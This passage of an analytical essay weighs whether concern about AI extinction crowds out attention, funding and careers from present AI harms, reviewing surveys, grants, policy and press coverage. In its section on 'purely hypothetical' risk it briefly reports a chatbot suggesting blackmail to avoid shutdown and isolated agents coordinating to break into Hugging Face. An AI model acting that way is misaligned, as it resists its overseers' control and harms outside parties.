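Grunewald then tried to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally. He estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk lowered searches about copyright by 0.3 standard deviations and raised searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, by the same amount. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. He named copyright as the one possible exception to his conclusion, but his estimate for "AI ethics" was also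 negative, at −0.1, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Searches for copyright and "AI ethics" had still risen overall. He called this evidence weak, because something his model left out could have affected searches about both existential risk and present harms.

Extinction doesn't seem to have come to dominate public concern about AI since then. In 2026, Tiku reported in *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer) that the Seismic Foundation had found the public ranked existential risk lowest among potential concerns about AI. The finding was unwelcome to Seismic, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues had already concluded in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), partly a Seismic project, that extinction messages had not produced sustained public mobilisation.

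### Policy attention

Governments could neglect present harms even if the public doesn't. Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues argue in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) that governments have done so. They reviewed research on large AI models and sorted the risks and harms it described into 14 categories, including discrimination, privacy violations and the exploitation of workers. They see a "visibility gap" between this research and two government efforts, the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process, which they say gave priority to speculative catastrophes. Their review shows that researchers had documented many harms that governments could have discussed, but it doesn't measure how much time officials spent on each.

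The summit is the critics' best example. Grunewald counted four roundtables on risks. Three dealt with subjects related to existential risk and one with democracy, rights and fairness, which he accepted as some evidence of crowding out. The organisers had said in advance that present harms were "best addressed by the existing international processes", along with each country's own laws. That division of labour is reasonable if those other processes do address present harms.

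Some work on present harms was going on, at least in the United States. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. He would more likely have done the reverse if fear of extinction had dominated the state's politics.

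Swoboda and colleagues also questioned the causes that critics propose. Investment in AI rose at the same time as talk of extinction, but ChatGPT could explain both. Technology executives have great influence over policy, but so did tobacco and energy executives, who played down the dangers of their products. A company that warned of extinction to escape regulation would also risk frightening politicians into regulating it sooner. The paper concludes that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported". It adds less independent evidence than it might seem to, because it relies on Grunewald for several of its trends and because Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

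Both analyses are limited because ChatGPT drew attention to AI in general. Laws and searches about present harms could therefore have increased even if concern about extinction kept them from increasing more. Newsom's bills show that politicians can address present harms while people around them discuss extinction, but not whether they would have passed more bills without that discussion.

*What Is AI Safety?* warns that developers could also benefit if "safety" comes to mean only future catastrophes, because they would be able to talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. A similar complaint in Scientific American called the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to Biden in summer 2023 "toothless" and accused the companies of hinting at theoretical apocalypses instead of emphasising real threats.

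At least one prominent critic has changed his mind about whether concern about extinction distracts from present harms. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, Narayanan, who co-writes the sceptical newsletter AI Snake Oil, said he had thought for over a year that he had been wrong about this, including in policy. He thought the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts since the executive order, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

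Other critics still make the claim. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the existential risk narrative an ideological distraction from surveillance and concentrated power. A September 2026 review of how people come to see AI as human-like, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, concluded that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals. It left open whether concern about extinction affects institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

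### Funding

Grunewald compared grants made before and after the spring of 2023 to three organisations that work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, which raised the yearly average from about $114,000 to $443,000. Ford's grants to Gebru's DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. The MacArthur Foundation's support for AI for the People rose from $100,000 a year to $175,000. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say how long they would take to spend it.

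None of this suggests that the field was losing donors. But Grunewald's figures end in 2023, and foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so he could rule out only a sudden collapse in funding.

Gebru could fairly answer that her side still has much less money. The largest of these grants is tiny compared with the nearly half a billion dollars Open Philanthropy had spent by mid-2023. But a difference in wealth doesn't show that one side took money from the other. That would be true only if Moskovitz and the other donors would otherwise have paid for work on biased algorithms. According to Tiku, the movement had turned to AI from global poverty, so charities that buy mosquito nets are more likely to have lost funding. Gebru's argument about research priorities is harder to dismiss, because a researcher who could work on either subject has a reason to choose the one with $100,000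 in prizes.

### Students' careers

Whether the student groups draw people away from work on present harms depends on what their members would have done otherwise. In his plan for SAIA, Mukobi named finance, tech and consulting as the alternatives. If most recruits would have gone into those fields, work on present harms loses very little. Mukobi's own earlier cause was animal welfare, so if his move to AI safety took effort away from another cause, it was probably that one.

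But even a small share of recruits could matter, because organisations working on present harms are small. If a quarter of the 80 or so people whom Kairos counted in full-time safety jobs would otherwise have joined groups like the Algorithmic Justice League, those groups lost about 20 potential staff, assuming they could have afforded to hire them. The groups lost nobody if all 80 would otherwise have joined banks and software companies. AI safety courses may also lead some students to work on present harms, since a computer science student can first hear about biased training data in such a course.

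Hoes and Gilardi didn't ask about careers, and Grunewald didn't include careers among his kinds of evidence. Counting how many people enter AI safety can't show whether they would otherwise have worked on present harms. A better test would compare the later jobs of applicants whom a programme such as SPAR narrowly accepted with those of applicants it narrowly rejected. If the rejected applicants more often went to work on present harms, the programme would be drawing people away from that work.

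Jeff Kaufman, commenting on *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, objected to the "fixed-pie framing" in Tiku's line about students prioritising rogue AI "over other threats". He was only partly right about individual students. Attention to AI can grow, but a student who takes a full-time job on alignment cannot also take one on housing discrimination.

### Polarised policy

Merve Hickok has suggested that polarisation could hinder work on present harms even if attention and money were plentiful. She is president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI. Tiku's 2026 article in The Philadelphia Inquirer describes safety donors on one side and, on the other, super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump, which label the safety community "doomers". Hickok said the money going into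 the two camps had polarised the field, and that policymakers now see AI safety as something to embrace or, like the Trump administration, to resist. In her view, this undermines their response to AI just when its effects on civil rights need more attention.

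## Whether the movement is unscientific, and whether the article was fair

Tiku also reported that critics call the AI safety movement unscientific and think its claims about existential risk "can sound closer to a religion than research". She didn't name any of these critics. The next person she quoted in the Anchorage Daily News reprint was Gebru, who complained about attention rather than method.

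Edwards made a more specific criticism of the movement's online forums. He noticed that they work like a form of peer review, since authors revise their posts in response to comments. He found the writing very readable but thought the process lacked the precision that comes from having experts check ideas. A journal editor can send a paper to a specialist who doubts its premises, while people who comment on a forum are mostly those who already find the subject worth reading about.

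### Ahmed's study of the community

Shazeda Ahmed, whom Tiku quoted on the movement's social structures, was studying it with four colleagues. Their paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska et al., 2024), came out in the journal First Monday in April 2024, nine months after the article. It treats AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and examines how its members keep it going. The researchers studied web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

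They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. Their introduction follows an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and reads safety research on the community's forums in the evenings. Such a student gets ideas, friends and career advice from much the same people, and could lose a lot by doubting the ideas.

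This explains how a belief spreads, not whether it is true. But it gives outsiders a reason to discount agreement within the community. If a thousand people learned an argument from the same few books and forums, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgments would be.

Ahmed was blunter in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. She described researchers posting work that is "not peer reviewed" and building on one another's posts very quickly because they feel the matter is urgent. She also said most of the people she had interviewed were "very earnest".

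Ahmed's research and Tiku's article are not fully independent. Ahmed said on the podcast that the Post's reporting on campus groups was "partially inspired by our work", so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

Her own paper also had an unusual review. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), the editors of the special issue that carried it said that contributors had reviewed one another's work. One editor, Jacob Metcalf, called this "supportive peer review", meant for papers that had struggled to get published, partly because earlier reviewers thought them too negative. This is fairly close to what Edwards saw on the forums, where sympathetic readers help authors improve their drafts.

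### How far academia is still cut out

Later reporting mostly supports Edwards. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said most academics considered alignment "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem.

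Safety researchers' usual defence for skipping peer review is that it is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years" elsewhere. Machine learning researchers of every kind now post papers before review, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. The lack of peer review therefore sets AI safety apart from medicine or physics more than from the rest of AI.

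*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. With only ten papers, the true share citing such checks could be as high as 28%. Navaie coded the papers alone and didn't code ordinary AI papers for comparison. The papers were about training, testing and understanding models, so the pilot doesn't assess anyone's forecast of extinction.

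Universities are more involved than they were in 2023. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in August 2026, maps who works with whom in AI safety and finds that researchers with mixed credentials connect universities with companies. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative chose Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the best-known academics worried about advanced AI, to give the first talk at its symposium on 3 April 2026. The political scientists Colin Kahl and Rob Reich were to speak in sessions on AI, and other speakers came from engineering, law and nuclear policy. In-person registration filled up, and student clubs had tables at lunch.

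SERI exists to study these risks and is partly funded by donors, so its symposium isn't evidence of what most Stanford professors think of them. But the programme presented rogue AI to people who work on nuclear weapons and pandemics and have no particular reason to accept a weak argument. Edwards had wanted more contact of that kind.

### Huw Price's "low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price thought critics were asking for the wrong standard of evidence. In his journal article *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) quoted Tiku's "purely hypothetical risk" and the line about religion as examples of dismissiveness. He then argued mainly against a Nature editorial published the week before her article, because he preferred to criticise an institution and because Nature has more authority in science. Price has a stake in the dispute, because he co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential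 Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, one of the donors Tiku named.

Price's principle is that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example was the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals on its booster rockets fail, managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the real figure nearer 1 in 100. Since AI might kill 8 billion people, Price wanted a much stricter limit and suggested a crude maximum of about 1 in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight.

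The principle is sound, but Price's figure doesn't follow from it. It comes from the risk people tolerate when they fly. NASA's target allowed 0.00007 expected deaths per launch (seven people multiplied by 1 in 100,000). Keeping expected deaths that low with 8 billion lives at stake would require a risk below about 1 in 114 trillion, and nobody could show that any new technology was that safe.

The principle is also a stronger argument for attention than for spending. At a risk of 1 in 10 million, AI would cause 800 expected deaths among people alive today. Even if Open Philanthropy's half a billion dollars removed that risk completely, it would cost $625,000 per life, far more than saving a life with mosquito nets. At a risk of 5%, expected deaths are 400 million, and the same money would save lives at $1,250 each if it removed only a thousandth of the risk. So the case for spending on this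 scale depends on the probability being far above Price's bar. Ahmed has called for the field's leading figures to say what society would lose if they are wrong, including the careers of the people they recruited.

Price considered the objection that a low enough bar would let anyone stop anything by imagining a big enough disaster. He replied that the claimed probabilities for AI are "very far from tiny", and cited a 2021 survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. That survey is a poor way to convince someone like Edwards, who objects to the community relying on its forums. Price's comparison with Challenger is also weak. As he said, the engineers lacked large statistical trials, but they had data about a particular seal, and nobody had comparable data about superintelligence.

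### What AI researchers expect

Larger surveys give Price better support. In 2023 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. In one question, they asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The audience at a public Harvard event gave a median of about 50% on a slightly altered version of the question, which suggests that people who seek out the subject are more worried than researchers in general.

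In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that the survey's framing favoured answers about existential risk. Grace defended the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The median answer was 5% for most wordings of the question and 10% for one about humans being unable to control advanced AI. So the result doesn't depend on one badly phrased question, but people given any version were asked to estimate the probability of something they might not otherwise have thought about.

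A team at University College London found much less concern when it surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). Karanam, a member of the team, answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still name misinformation as the bigger worry. The team collected the answers in summer 2024, according to *Visions, values, voices* (2025). AI Impacts puts the response rates at 15% for its own survey and 4% for UCL's, so people with strong views could have skewed either result.

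Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off, as the paper clip machine does. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Learning the arguments may persuade people, but people who are already worried may also be more likely to read them.

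The most recent forecasts, from May and June 2026, are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. AI experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Their median estimate was 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI advances slowly, and 1% and 10% if it advances rapidly. A catastrophe on that scale could leave billions of survivors, so the chance of extinction should be lower. All these figures are opinions about something that has never happened, but even 0.08% is 8,000 times Price's threshold.

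### "Purely hypothetical" in December 2026

Human extinction from AI is still hypothetical, but calling it "purely" hypothetical is harder to defend now that researchers have experiments and incidents to argue about. In one Anthropic experiment, a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported that hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

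Such incidents make one step in the extinction argument more believable, because they show that AI systems can get around restrictions and act together in ways their developers didn't intend. They don't show that an AI would want to kill people, that it could seize enough computers and factories to do so, or that it could keep people from stopping it. People may also read too much into them. Transformer quotes researchers who compare studies of "scheming" AI with the ape language research of the 1970s, in which a close-knit group of scientists saw what they hoped to see.

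Edwards predicted that humans would stay in the loop for "20 or 30 years." That was wrong within about three years if he meant that a person would approve each important action, but it has held so far if he meant that people would still be able to step in and shut systems down. The AI takeover he had been asked about hasn't happened, though most of the period he named is still to come.

### The dispute over tone

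Three people in the forum thread *Washington Post article about EA university groups* discussed whether the article's tone and headline were fair. Nathan Young judged the article "within tolerance" and "pretty supportive". Jeff Kaufman thought Tiku had tried to present the facts accurately but mostly wanted to promote controversy, and he put her tone about 40% of the way from unsupportive to supportive. Linch Zhang agreed that journalists usually don't write their own headlines, but called this point a distraction because people who complain about a bad headline don't usually care which employee wrote it.

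Kaufman's examples vary in strength. He objected that "purely hypothetical" applied equally to the autonomous weapons that worried Edwards. That was debatable even in 2023, and Edwards's other two examples, surveillance and misinformation, were plainly real. Kaufman was right that human extinction from any cause is hypothetical, including extinction from nuclear winter, which Tiku called a "familiar" threat.

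He also complained that Tiku brought up Holden Karnofsky's family ties when describing a 2016 blog post, which Karnofsky wrote before those ties became a conflict. Tiku noted that the wife and brother-in-law of Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had co-founded Anthropic. They started the company in 2021, so the connection can't explain why he wrote the post. But in 2023 Open Philanthropy was paying to train students who might go on to work at companies such as Anthropic. Tiku would have done better to mention the connection when discussing that funding, where readers had good reason to know about it.

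Kaufman considered the Bostrom controversy largely irrelevant. It seems relevant enough, since Mukobi's group stopped handing out Bostrom's book because of it.

Kaufman's best example is Tiku's phrase "dorm-room musings accepted at face value in the forums", which she didn't attribute to Edwards or anyone else. It contradicts her report two paragraphs earlier that forum authors revise their work when commenters criticise it. Kaufman could also have cited the unnamed critics who compared the movement to a religion. Tiku quoted no working alignment researchers. The idea's defenders in her article were a student, a foundation's spokesman and an epidemiologist, so readers never learned how a specialist would answer the charge that it was unscientific.

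### Tiku's 2026 article

Tiku returned to the subject in April 2026, in the article about video creators that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted. She still traced the movement's growth to wealthy donors, called its central fear a "more theoretical topic", and noted its eccentricities, including a speaker who arrived on inline skates.

But by this time the movement was trying to reach the general public. Creators at a fellowship in Berkeley had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. The nonprofit ControlAI got 1.6 million views from one paid collaboration, while all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026 got about 8,000. Tiku also quoted more people from the movement explaining their reasons, and described the well-funded political groups opposing them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told her that many safety advocates risked being "too cozy with AI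 companies".

She found a better example of unscientific behaviour than any in her first article. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, posted one about Anthropic's blackmail experiment that got few views. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. This is a criticism of how some people publicise the research, not of the research itself.

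Tiku also wrote that most AI experts see "no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the entire species". She cited no survey, and none of the surveys above included that question. If "imminent" means within a few years, the statement fits the 2026 forecasts, in which the median expert put the chance of even a lesser catastrophe by 2030 at 1% or less. But it fits poorly with the evidence about the longer term. In Field's survey, 78% of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and in Grace's, the typical researcher put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more. A reader who missed the word "imminent" would think that most experts dismiss the danger.
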